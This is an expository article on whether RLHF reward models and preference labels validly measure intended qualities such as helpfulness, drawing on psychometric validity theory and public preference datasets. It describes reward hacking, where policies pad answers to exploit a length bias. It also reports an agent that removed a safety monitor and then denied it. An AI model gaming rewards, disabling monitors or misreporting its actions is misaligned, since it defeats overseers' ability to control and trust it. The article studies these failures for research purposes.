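# Checking whether reward model training targets measure what developers intend

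## Reward models, preference labels and the idea of validity

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how good the response is. Developers train a language model by adjusting it until its responses earn high scores. A simple program can score tasks that have an answer key, such as arithmetic, but scoring advice, summaries and poems requires judgement. For these, people or other AI models compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits the reward model to their choices. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It started in game playing and robotics in 2017 and was being used for text summarization by 2020 (Gehrmann, 2025, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*).

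Suppose a developer wants a model that gives helpful answers, and hires raters to say which of two answers is more helpful. The raters work fast, and long answers look thorough, so they pick the longer one somewhat more often than its contents deserve. The reward model is trained on their choices, so its scores partly measure length, and a language model trained to raise those scores starts to pad its answers.

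Researchers have observed each of these steps in practice. Annotators in several separate data-collection efforts tended to choose the longer response, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), and long responses are over-represented among the preferred responses in preference datasets. Reward models often give long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold type and exclamation marks as other features that can raise a score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes language models whose responses grew longer with each round of training because length raised the score whether or not the content improved.

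Developers have known for years that reward models can favor longer answers, but attempts to correct this have sometimes produced the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer (about 184 words on average), a correct answer (about 171) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477). A reward model that ignores length should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without padding, but none of the five did. An older model did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, yet usually ranked the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, favored shorter answers and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct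 one.

### From a comparison to a trained policy

A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and records a judgement, called the preference label. Lambert's RLHF course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes a five-point scale that allows a tie and an eight-point scale, from early work on Anthropic's Claude models, that forces the rater to favour one response. Nearly all developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won, so "slightly better" and "far better" enter training as the same label.

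To turn these labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring the strengths of competitors from the results of paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. If r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 1.5, the difference is 0.5 and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A 62% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

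The developer fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. In the example, a rater who chooses A adds 0.47 to the sum and a rater who chooses B adds 0.97, so the second label has a larger effect on the scores. The calculation includes no measure of helpfulness. If the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 62% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores it half a point higher.

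The policy is the language model that the developer now trains to earn a high reward. Its usual training objective has two parts:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward for responses y that the policy π generates for prompts x. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing strange text that no rater judged and that happens to score well. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), which is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

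That factor shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong one in the policy. Suppose the long answer has the half-point advantage for length, and the starting model writes the long and short answers equally often. At β = 1, the odds of the long answer over the short one become e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, which matches the raters' 62 to 38 split. At β = 0.1, they become e^5, or about 148 to 1. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, but a weaker penalty on drift still makes the policy exaggerate whatever preferences the reward contains.

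The labels also leave something open. Add any constant c to the score of every response to one prompt, and each difference stays as it was:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

With c = 100, the two responses above score 102.0 and 101.5, and the prediction is still 0.62. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. The labels therefore determine only the differences between scores within a prompt. The overall level of a trained reward model's scores for each prompt comes from the network's design, its initial weights and the other details of fitting. So a score of 3 for a tax answer and 1 for a poem is no evidence that raters would think better of the tax answer, and a developer who keeps every response that scores above 2 is relying on information that no rater supplied. Policy training is unaffected, because the constant multiplies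 the weight of every possible response to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one.

The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Models* explains that Bradley-Terry strengths have meaningful differences but no true zero, so even within a single prompt, one response can be half a point better than another but never "twice as good". If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern. The chapter also points out that Bradley-Terry has the same mathematical form as the Rasch model, which test makers use to place a person's ability and a question's difficulty on one scale. Reward modelling thus borrows part of the theory of educational testing, though this is rarely mentioned. According to the chapter, a well-behaved scale does not necessarily measure the intended quality. A coding benchmark can yield an orderly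 scale of how much each model has memorized, and by the same reasoning a reward model could fit every label and yield an orderly scale of response length.

### Construct, reliability and validity

Psychologists call a quality like helpfulness a construct, meaning something a measure is supposed to capture but nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) were concerned with attributes of people, such as anxiety. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) uses "score" more broadly, for any summary of consistent behaviour or performance, including ratings, and applies it to attributes of objects too, such as the quality of artistic products. The reward for a piece of text is a score in this sense.

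A school test measures the pupil who answers it, but in RLHF the raters do the answering and the developer wants to measure the texts. The raters are therefore part of the instrument, and their closest equivalent in testing is examiners who mark essays. The chapter *Validity* in the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint rulebook of the main American professional bodies in the field, calls for evidence that such judges apply the intended criteria and ignore irrelevant features such as handwriting.

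Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. Classical test theory writes an observed score X as a true score T plus an error E, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If observed scores have a variance of 10 and true scores a variance of 6, reliability is 0.6. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition and other basics in a short primer. The true score is the average a measure would reach over endless repetitions, so it includes any bias that recurs every time, and a rater who always picks the longer answer, whatever it contains, is perfectly reliable.

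Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score. One of the two main threats Messick names is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores differ because of something other than the construct, as when length affects a reward that should track helpfulness. He specifies that this variance is reliable, so hiring more raters of the same kind reduces random error but not their shared preference for length. The variance can raise or lower scores. When padding raises a weak answer's score, Messick calls it construct-irrelevant easiness. The newer reward models that penalized correct answers for their length show construct-irrelevant difficulty.

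Construct underrepresentation is the opposite fault, in which the measure leaves out part of the construct. If raters compare two computer programs by reading them and never run either, their labels will largely omit whether the code works. Reward models can have the same fault. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of wrong answers and found that all five models scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged one. If the developer counts candour about uncertainty as part of helpfulness, these rewards leave it out. The same result could equally be described as irrelevant credit for a confident tone, so a single finding may illustrate both threats to validity. Messick holds that both operate in every assessment.

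Which differences count as irrelevant depends on where the developer draws the boundary of the construct, a matter Messick calls "tricky and contentious". His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power". Similarly, extra length is padding in a reply to a yes-or-no question but needed in a detailed guide, so a reward model that ignores length is not necessarily more valid. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods for weakening the link between reward and length. Both methods weakened it, but they also lowered overall agreement with the preference labels and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer.

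### Validity belongs to an interpretation and a use

Early testers treated validity as a correlation. A test was valid for whatever it predicted, which they called the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl asked what to do when no criterion is fully adequate. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. If the tester claims only that the test predicts sweating, the correlation is enough evidence. If the tester claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation has other possible explanations. The test might measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the student's finances should produce a different result. The tester now needs several kinds of evidence, including some chosen because it could count against the claim. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that testers validate "a principle for making inferences"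 rather than the test itself.

Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy on held-out preference labels, which closely parallels judging a test by its correlation with a criterion. High accuracy is evidence that a reward model predicts raters' choices. Showing that it measures helpfulness requires other evidence, because a model that had learned raters' bias toward longer responses would also score well.

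By 1995 Messick had unified the older kinds of validity under construct validity and added the consequences of using a score to the evidence that a validator must weigh. Michael Kane later made validation more practical by treating it as an argument with separate steps. As Peh and colleagues summarize them, the steps go from a performance to a score, from that score to performance on similar tasks, from there to performance in the real domain, and finally to a decision. For a reward model, they would go from a rater's reading of two answers to a label, from the labelled prompts to similar prompts, from there to helpfulness in actual use, and finally to the decision to train a policy on the score. Any step can fail even if the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

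The *Validity* chapter rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" when no interpretation is specified. In its example, evidence for using a mathematics test to place students in courses does not justify using the test to evaluate their teachers. Similarly, a reward model can be used to predict raters' choices, filter a dataset or train a policy, and evidence for one of these uses may not support another. The chapter also says that whoever puts a test to a new use must supply the evidence for it. By that rule, a team that downloads a published reward model and trains a policy on it must supply evidence that the model is valid for that use.

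Not everyone agrees that validity should cover both interpretation and use. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the field has made one word cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the consensus definition, which treats the two as a single idea. Cizek's distinction is useful here because a reward model could rank ordinary answers by helpfulness quite well and still be a poor training target. But the two questions are hard to keep separate in RLHF, because training changes the answers that the reward model has to score, and evidence about what the scores mean that a developer collects before training may no longer hold afterwards.

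### Three gaps

If a policy writes padded answers, something went wrong between the developer's intention and the policy's behaviour. The fault could be in any of three places, and each needs a different fix.

Labels may not measure what the developer intended. For example, the developer may want raters to judge helpfulness, but raters who are hurried or unsure of the instructions may record something else. Better modelling cannot fix this, since a reward model that reproduced every label exactly would also reproduce the raters' mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that some labels express no preference at all, so developers should ask whether raters' responses are preferences before asking how to combine them. The size of the gap between labels and intentions also depends on what labels are supposed to express, which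 is disputed.

Fitting a reward model to preference labels can introduce errors of its own. The model may miss a distinction that raters drew consistently, or apply a pattern in the labels to prompts where it does not hold. Held-out accuracy measures only this kind of error. Even that check came late. Gehrmann notes that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, contains no evaluation of its reward model. However, a reward model that departs from its labels is not necessarily worse for it. Cronbach and Meehl recall that the Binet intelligence scale first won acceptance because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgements, and that psychologists later came to trust it over the teachers. A reward model that pools many thousands of noisy labels may similarly be more consistent than any one rater, though pooling does not correct errors that the raters share. It can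 also be hard to locate the source of an error. In the experiment by Fein and colleagues, the overcorrected models' penalty for length might have come from the curated data or from fitting, and testing the finished reward model cannot distinguish between the two.

The last gap is between the reward model and the trained policy. A reward model can rank an ordinary sample of responses well but misjudge the unusual ones that a policy finds when it is trained to get high scores, a failure known as reward hacking. Lambert calls accuracy on reward-model benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy" and observes that developers train reward models to classify preferences accurately, although they want a good policy.

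Outsiders can rarely follow one case across all three gaps. Companies seldom publish the instructions they give to raters, and Lambert finds very few open models released with both their human preference data and the method used to collect it. He describes the link from data to behaviour as largely unaudited. Most public evidence therefore comes from open preference datasets, AI judges (language models that rate or compare responses) and published reward models. A study of any one of these usually covers only one gap.

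## Stating what the labels are meant to measure

Developers need to write down what they intend preference labels to measure before anyone audits the labels. The only existing record of that intention may be a word such as "helpful" in the instructions to raters. Whether raters' preference for long answers is a fault, for example, depends on how the developer defines helpfulness. A developer who chooses the definition after seeing the audit's results can excuse any result.

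Test makers collect what they call content evidence by comparing a test with the definition of what it is meant to measure. They describe the domain in writing, divide it into parts and decide how much of the test to give each part. Experts, preferably people who did not write the items, then match every item to a part. A part with no items points to construct underrepresentation, and an item that fits no part may introduce construct-irrelevant variance. The experts also review the instructions and scoring rules, because changing the wording can change what an item measures.

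In a preference dataset, an item consists of a prompt, two responses and the question that the rater answers, so reviewers have to check more than the range of topics. A thousand medical prompts can't show how much raters value accuracy if the two responses to each prompt are equally accurate. Content evidence also covers only the materials, and raters who skim the instructions can label well-chosen items poorly.

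### Three accounts of what annotators do

A definition also has to specify whose judgement counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, or raters. On the extension account, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. On the evidence account, they supply information about a fact, such as a safe dose, or about a community's attitudes, such as what people find offensive. On the authority account, they help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider population.

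Suppose a developer thinks a joke is harmless and an annotator labels it offensive. If the annotator's job is to extend the developer's judgement, the label is an error and the developer can overrule it. If annotators supply evidence of what the public finds offensive, the label is a data point, and deleting it biases the estimate. If annotators hold authority, the label may be part of a legitimate decision that the developer ought to respect. Coyne, however, finds it implausible that a lone annotator has such authority. A group could acquire it if its members were a random or representative sample and the designers consented to be bound, but designers seldom consent explicitly.

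The accounts lead to different ways of hiring, instructing and checking annotators:

| Account | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' labels, or among annotators |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among annotators |
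| Evidence about attitudes | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither kind of agreement |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither kind of agreement |

These accounts also call for different calculations. Say 70 of 100 annotators prefer response A. On the extension account, the developer can treat the other 30 as noise and record one win for A. If the aim is to learn a community's attitudes, the 70% is what the developer wants to measure. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all 100 choices gives a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Fitting it to the single win gives no finite gap for that pair, because a larger gap always makes the win more probable. Only other labels or the limits of training then hold the gap down.

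InstructGPT is the clearest example of extension. As Coyne recounts, OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and, by proxy, to those of OpenAI. They wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. People who applied to be labellers faced a "soft" rejection if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The researchers also compared applicants' rankings of responses with their own and graded the answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. This screening is sensible if the labels are meant to measure the researchers' judgement, but if they are meant to measure helpfulness to users, it may remove the people best placed to show the researchers where they are wrong.

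Even this project was inconsistent about what its labels were meant to measure. OpenAI asked applicants to assess how well they could identify sensitive speech for different groups, an ability that matters more if annotators are supplying knowledge the researchers lack. It instructed annotators to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not specify whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suspects that this kind of vagueness partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

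In the same year, Anthropic's researchers instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They did not filter the workers by agreement, hoping that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. Coyne classes this approach under the evidence account, although the researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which let some of the researchers' own views influence the labels.

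### How much latitude principles leave

Written principles limit how an annotator can interpret a word like "harmless", but they cannot settle every case. In one item from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, a user asks how to convince a friend of atheism. One response asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. The other asks whether it would help to consider how belief in God can be good for the friend. The annotator chose the second response, which a principle of balance favours, although a principle of helpfulness favours the first.

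In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this latitude discretion and propose ways to measure it. They studied pairs of responses from two public safety datasets: 2,354 from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that sought public input on a chatbot's rules. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which response followed each principle better, or that neither clearly did.

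The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. On the rest, either no principle favoured a response, or at least one did and none opposed it, which the researchers call consensus. They then calculated how often the human label went against a consensus:

arbitrariness = P(label opposes the principles | the principles are in consensus)

The result was 28.9% for HH-RLHF and 14.4% for the overall labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. "Arbitrariness" is a strong word for these figures, which are better read as a measure of how poorly the list of principles, as GPT-4o applies it, fits the human labels. The researchers borrowed the list because neither dataset came with a complete set of guiding principles, and a consensus can rest on one principle when the other 20 don't favor either response. An annotator who cared about something not on the list, or who read "reject cruelty" differently from GPT-4o, counts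 as arbitrary. When GPT-4o itself chose the better response, it opposed the consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect, since the consensus came from its own judgments.

When principles conflict, the labels show which one took priority. Buyl and colleagues ranked principles by fitting these outcomes with the logistic formula used in reward modelling, comparing principles instead of responses. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom. This ranking fits a dataset about avoiding harm, but priorities inferred from choices may differ from those a developer would state.

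To see whether reward models reproduce these priorities, the researchers measured the share of principle pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Identical rankings score 0% and reversed ones 100%. Two reward models that they trained on HH-RLHF differed from the human ranking by 14% and 21%, and two trained on PKU-SafeRLHF differed by about 16%. The most downloaded public reward model for each dataset, which was also trained on other data, differed by 28% and 36%. The researchers' own reward models also went against the consensus at rates of about 22% on HH-RLHF and 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF, nearly as often as the annotators did. Training therefore reproduced much of how the annotators had used their discretion, including any flaws in their judgments.

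The researchers then trained language models on these rewards. The trained models differed from the human rankings by 44% to 71%, and were no closer than before training. But the researchers asked the models to pick the better of two responses and did not examine responses the models wrote, so the result is weak evidence about how training changed the models' behaviour.

### From a published value to observable criteria

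A developer can reduce this latitude by publishing what it wants. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version in October 2026. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Spec gives a stated construct to work from, but it concerns models rather than raters, so it cannot show what OpenAI's private labels measure.

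Take honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The definition has three parts, and each needs an observable criterion. One possible translation, which is not OpenAI's, would be:

| Part of the definition | Observable criterion | What a rater needs besides the response |
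|---|---|---|
| What the model knows | The response does not contradict what the model answers when nothing in the prompt favours one answer | The model's answers to several neutral versions of the question |
| What the model does | The response reports the model's actions correctly and leaves out none that matter to the user | A log of those actions |
| What the model is uncertain about | Claims marked "probably" are right about as often as the word suggests | Many such claims, with the correct answers |

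A rater who sees only two responses cannot apply any of these. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A rater who read a denial like that without the log would have no reason to mark it down.

Writing the criteria also clarifies boundaries that the word "honesty" leaves unclear. A model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training is inaccurate but, on this definition, not dishonest. A developer who also wants accuracy has to include it under another label, perhaps care, which covers doing work that people can rely on. One-sided essays are another hard case. Newsroom America reports that users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear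 it. Raters need to know this, or some will penalize one-sided essays that users requested.

OpenAI wrote the definition, so its raters would be extending OpenAI's judgement. But the definition refers to facts that don't depend on OpenAI's preferences. Coyne allows for this combination, and says that designers who want annotators to track an independent standard should recruit people who can track it rather than people who think like the designers. Here, those would be raters who can read a log or check a source.

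Other parts of the Spec fit ordinary preference labels less well. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage criticizing models that optimize "for immediate approval". Under the passage, GPT should consider how users might respond if given relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately. A rater who spends a few minutes on two answers records something close to immediate approval. To measure the more informed response, a developer might give the rater the missing information and ask again.

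Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. Such examples are also a problem for training raters, because when every interpretation of the instructions gives the same answer, developers can't tell which interpretation a rater has adopted.

The construct can also change. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the February 2025 version, which included default guidance on formatting and a warm, empathetic conversational style. The 2026 version drops most detailed style guidance. Raters who followed the earlier text may have rewarded a tone that OpenAI no longer asks for, so a developer needs to record which version of the definition each label was based on. People also disagree about what counts as style. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treated a section on loving humanity as style guidance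 and cut it back.

### One question or a rubric

Annotators can answer "Which is better?" quickly, but the label doesn't record their reason or any trade-off they made. PKU-SafeRLHF collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Its annotators chose the more helpful response on quality, clarity and relevance alone, and used 19 categories of harm to help them choose the safer one. If response A is more helpful and response B is safer, the two labels record both facts. A single overall label would record only which response the annotator preferred, not how they weighed helpfulness against safety.

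Buyl and colleagues compared the priorities behind the three kinds of label. The overall ranking differed from the helpfulness ranking by 26% and from the safety ranking by 32%, so neither label could replace the overall one. The researchers conclude that the overall labels put helpfulness first, but each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the difference between them is weak evidence for this.

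A rubric goes further and lists the criteria, each with its own score, which the developer usually adds up with weights. Suppose answer A is fully accurate but falsely claims to have checked a source, while B has one small mistake and admits that it could not open the source. Let accuracy be 1 for A and 0.8 for B, and truthful reporting 0 for A and 1 for B. With weights a and t, the totals are:

A = a
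B = 0.8a + t

B wins whenever t is more than a fifth of a. The weights are therefore part of the definition, and someone has to choose and justify them. Coyne points out that a single reward already contains an implicit weighting, so a rubric only makes the choice explicit. Coyne also cites work by Ivison and colleagues in which annotations of separate aspects outperformed overall annotations.

But a rubric can omit things a rater answering the open question would notice. A response may meet every criterion and still be condescending. Fixed weights also cannot adjust for an emergency in which speed matters more than completeness. Longer lists do not remove the need for judgement either. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would leave fewer pairs where no principle favours either response, but would probably create more conflicts between principles. They expect more specific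 principles to have the opposite effects.

When an AI judge applies the rubric, some of the definition remains unwritten. In Constitutional AI, a language model ranks responses using principles that people chose. Coyne observes that the designers' preferences enter through the choice of principles, while the model's interpretation of the words comes from its training text. An expert review of the principles would not show whether the model interprets them as the designers do.

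### Whether helpfulness is one thing

All this assumes that the labels are meant to measure something definite. Coyne denies that helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness is a single construct, and cites research that divides helpfulness into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. People also disagree about how much each part matters, and raters may interpret "helpfulness" differently. On this view, there is no fixed definition of "helpfulness" to check the labels against.

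A developer can validate labels against a stated definition even if others disagree with that definition. For example, evidence could refute the claim "These labels follow our published definition of honesty" even if other people define honesty differently. If a quality has several parts, the developer can define and check each one, and Coyne likewise recommends a separate annotation process for each. This validation can show only that the labels match the developer's definition. The definition may still be poor, and critics can still attack it as paternalistic or incomplete.

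The reply also limits what the developer may say in public. A company that picks raters because they agree with its staff can present their labels as its own policy, but it has no evidence for presenting them as the public's view. Coyne calls doing so misattribution and warns that it can make responsibility for harm appear to shift to annotators when the developer has kept most of the control.

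## Repeated ratings: whether one person's labels are stable

Once a developer has defined what the labels should measure, the simplest check on a rater is to ask the same question twice. In a test-retest design, a rater judges some items, works on other material, and then judges the same items again without knowing they are repeats. For scores on a scale, the correlation between the two rounds estimates reliability, since the random errors in the two rounds are unrelated. For a choice between two responses, the developer counts how often the rater picks the same one. If the rounds are only minutes apart, raters may remember their answers and repeat them, which makes the labels look more reliable than they are, but after a year raters may have changed their minds for good reasons.

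In a reworded-item design, the rater scores two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. A rater who attends to the request should score them alike. This can expose a fault that repeating the same prompt misses, because a rater who reacts to an alarming word will react to it each time that prompt appears. The design's weakness is that someone has to decide whether the two wordings are equivalent.

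Labels have to be reasonably stable to be valid. If a rater's answers change at random from one day to the next, they cannot measure helpfulness or anything else. But stable labels can still be invalid. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting, when the developer meant informative, would pass every retest, as would the rater who always picks the longer answer.

### How random error hides a relationship

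Random error also weakens any later check that correlates the ratings with something else. Suppose that the errors in two measures, X and Y, are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. They then add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, but they increase the variance of both, so the correlation shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Under the attenuation formula, two measures of exactly the same quality would correlate at the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If raters' scores have a reliability of 0.5 and an expert assessment of the same answers has a reliability of 0.8, that correlation is the square root of 0.4, or only about 0.63. An auditor would be wrong to take that figure as proof that the raters were missing part of the quality.

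Dividing an observed correlation by the same square root gives an estimate of the true correlation. With these reliabilities, an observed 0.40 becomes 0.63. The correction fails if the raters' errors are related to the experts' errors. For example, if both groups like long answers, that shared taste raises the observed correlation, and the correction magnifies the increase.

*PRISM* (2026), a study of AI judges unrelated to the dataset of the same name discussed below, handles noise in a similar way. It scores summaries of 100 documents in ten separate runs and multiplies the deviations in one run by those in another. Independent noise averages out of these products, so they estimate only the part of the judge's behaviour that recurs. That part includes any mistake the judge makes in all ten runs.

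Some randomness in preference labels is harmless, because the Bradley-Terry model already assumes that raters sometimes choose the lower-scoring response. A rater who picks A 75% of the time will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), yet the labels correctly imply a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1 points. Random guesses shrink the gap but don't reverse it. If 30% of the labels are coin flips and the rest favour A 80% of the time, A wins 71% overall and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90. But an influence that pushes most raters the same way, such as an alarming word, can reverse the order.

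### Similar items in two public datasets

Developers seldom ask anyone to rate the same response twice, so most preference datasets cannot be used to check whether a person's labels are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that some labels express no preference, looked for accidental repeats in two public datasets.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and most of them went on to talk with language models about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening prompt. Participants rated every answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants did not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at a time. The task took about 70 minutes.

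In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. A question about the weather illustrated the bottom of the scale, and a question about trafficking children illustrated the top. Most prompts were of intermediate harm, where people tend to disagree. The participants rated the prompts without seeing any responses, so these scores are less like an ordinary reward target than PRISM's scores are.

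Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-embedding model to find similar items that the same person had rated. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts within raters.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
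| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

The two PRISM percentages look contradictory, and the difference in how they weight raters probably doesn't explain the gap. The pooled rate gives more weight to raters with many pairs, while the median counts every rater once. According to an appendix to the paper, earlier drafts reported that only 26.55% of PRISM raters had any inconsistent pair. If that figure describes the 683 pairs, almost three quarters of the raters had no inconsistent pairs, so the median rater's share would be zero.

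The 56% seems to come from a much larger pool. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity cut-off and covers 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' dataset, contains 42,306 pairs of answers from different models to the same opening prompt, so the larger pool probably consists mostly of these. Rating one model's answer 80 and another's 40 expresses a preference, which the slider was meant to record. The 56% is therefore poor evidence that the typical rater is inconsistent.

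Even the 20% figure only partly measures whether raters repeat their own labels. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the two responses were not identical, so the rater may have been reacting to a real difference.

The PluriHarms total has a similar fault, because it counts some expected differences as inconsistencies. Its 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of the pairs the researchers expected a careful rater to find one prompt more harmful. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils. The paper's later breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons, the rater had scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected.

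The other three pairs, which the researchers judged equivalent, are a better test. Of 281 comparisons, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

| What both prompts ask about | Mean harm rating for each wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

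Many people gave the two app prompts quite different scores, but the differences went in both directions and the averages were nearly the same. They would have little effect on a reward model trained on many such ratings. The reactor prompts are more worrying, because one wording scored 15 points higher on average, and one rater gave that wording 100 and the other wording 0. The higher-scoring version mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown. Either the raters responded to surface wording or they saw a difference in danger that the researchers did not.

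### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

An unstable answer can have several causes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same survey question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. An answer can also be unstable because it expresses a constructed preference, a real judgement that people form on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

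Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes from training or downweight them, since those answers carry no information about what the rater values. For constructed preferences, they recommend asking better questions, because the answers carry information about some of the considerations involved.

To see which kinds occur in practice, they narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 of the pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences and four (9%) as measurement artifacts, meaning confusion or carelessness. They described the remaining pair as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

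In the most striking example of a non-attitude, a model answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and one person rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100. One example of a constructed preference involved a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could reasonably seem balanced or evasive. One rater scored it 87 and 54. Among the artifacts, a response that only repeated the user's prompt received scores of 47 and 1.

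The researchers assigned these labels from their own reading of the content, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. They coded each case on five features, one of which was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They judged that nobody could hold one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes. But a rater might have liked the friendly greeting on one occasion and found it useless on another. The researchers also cite the strong link between content and category as support for the scheme, although their coding rules largely guarantee that link.

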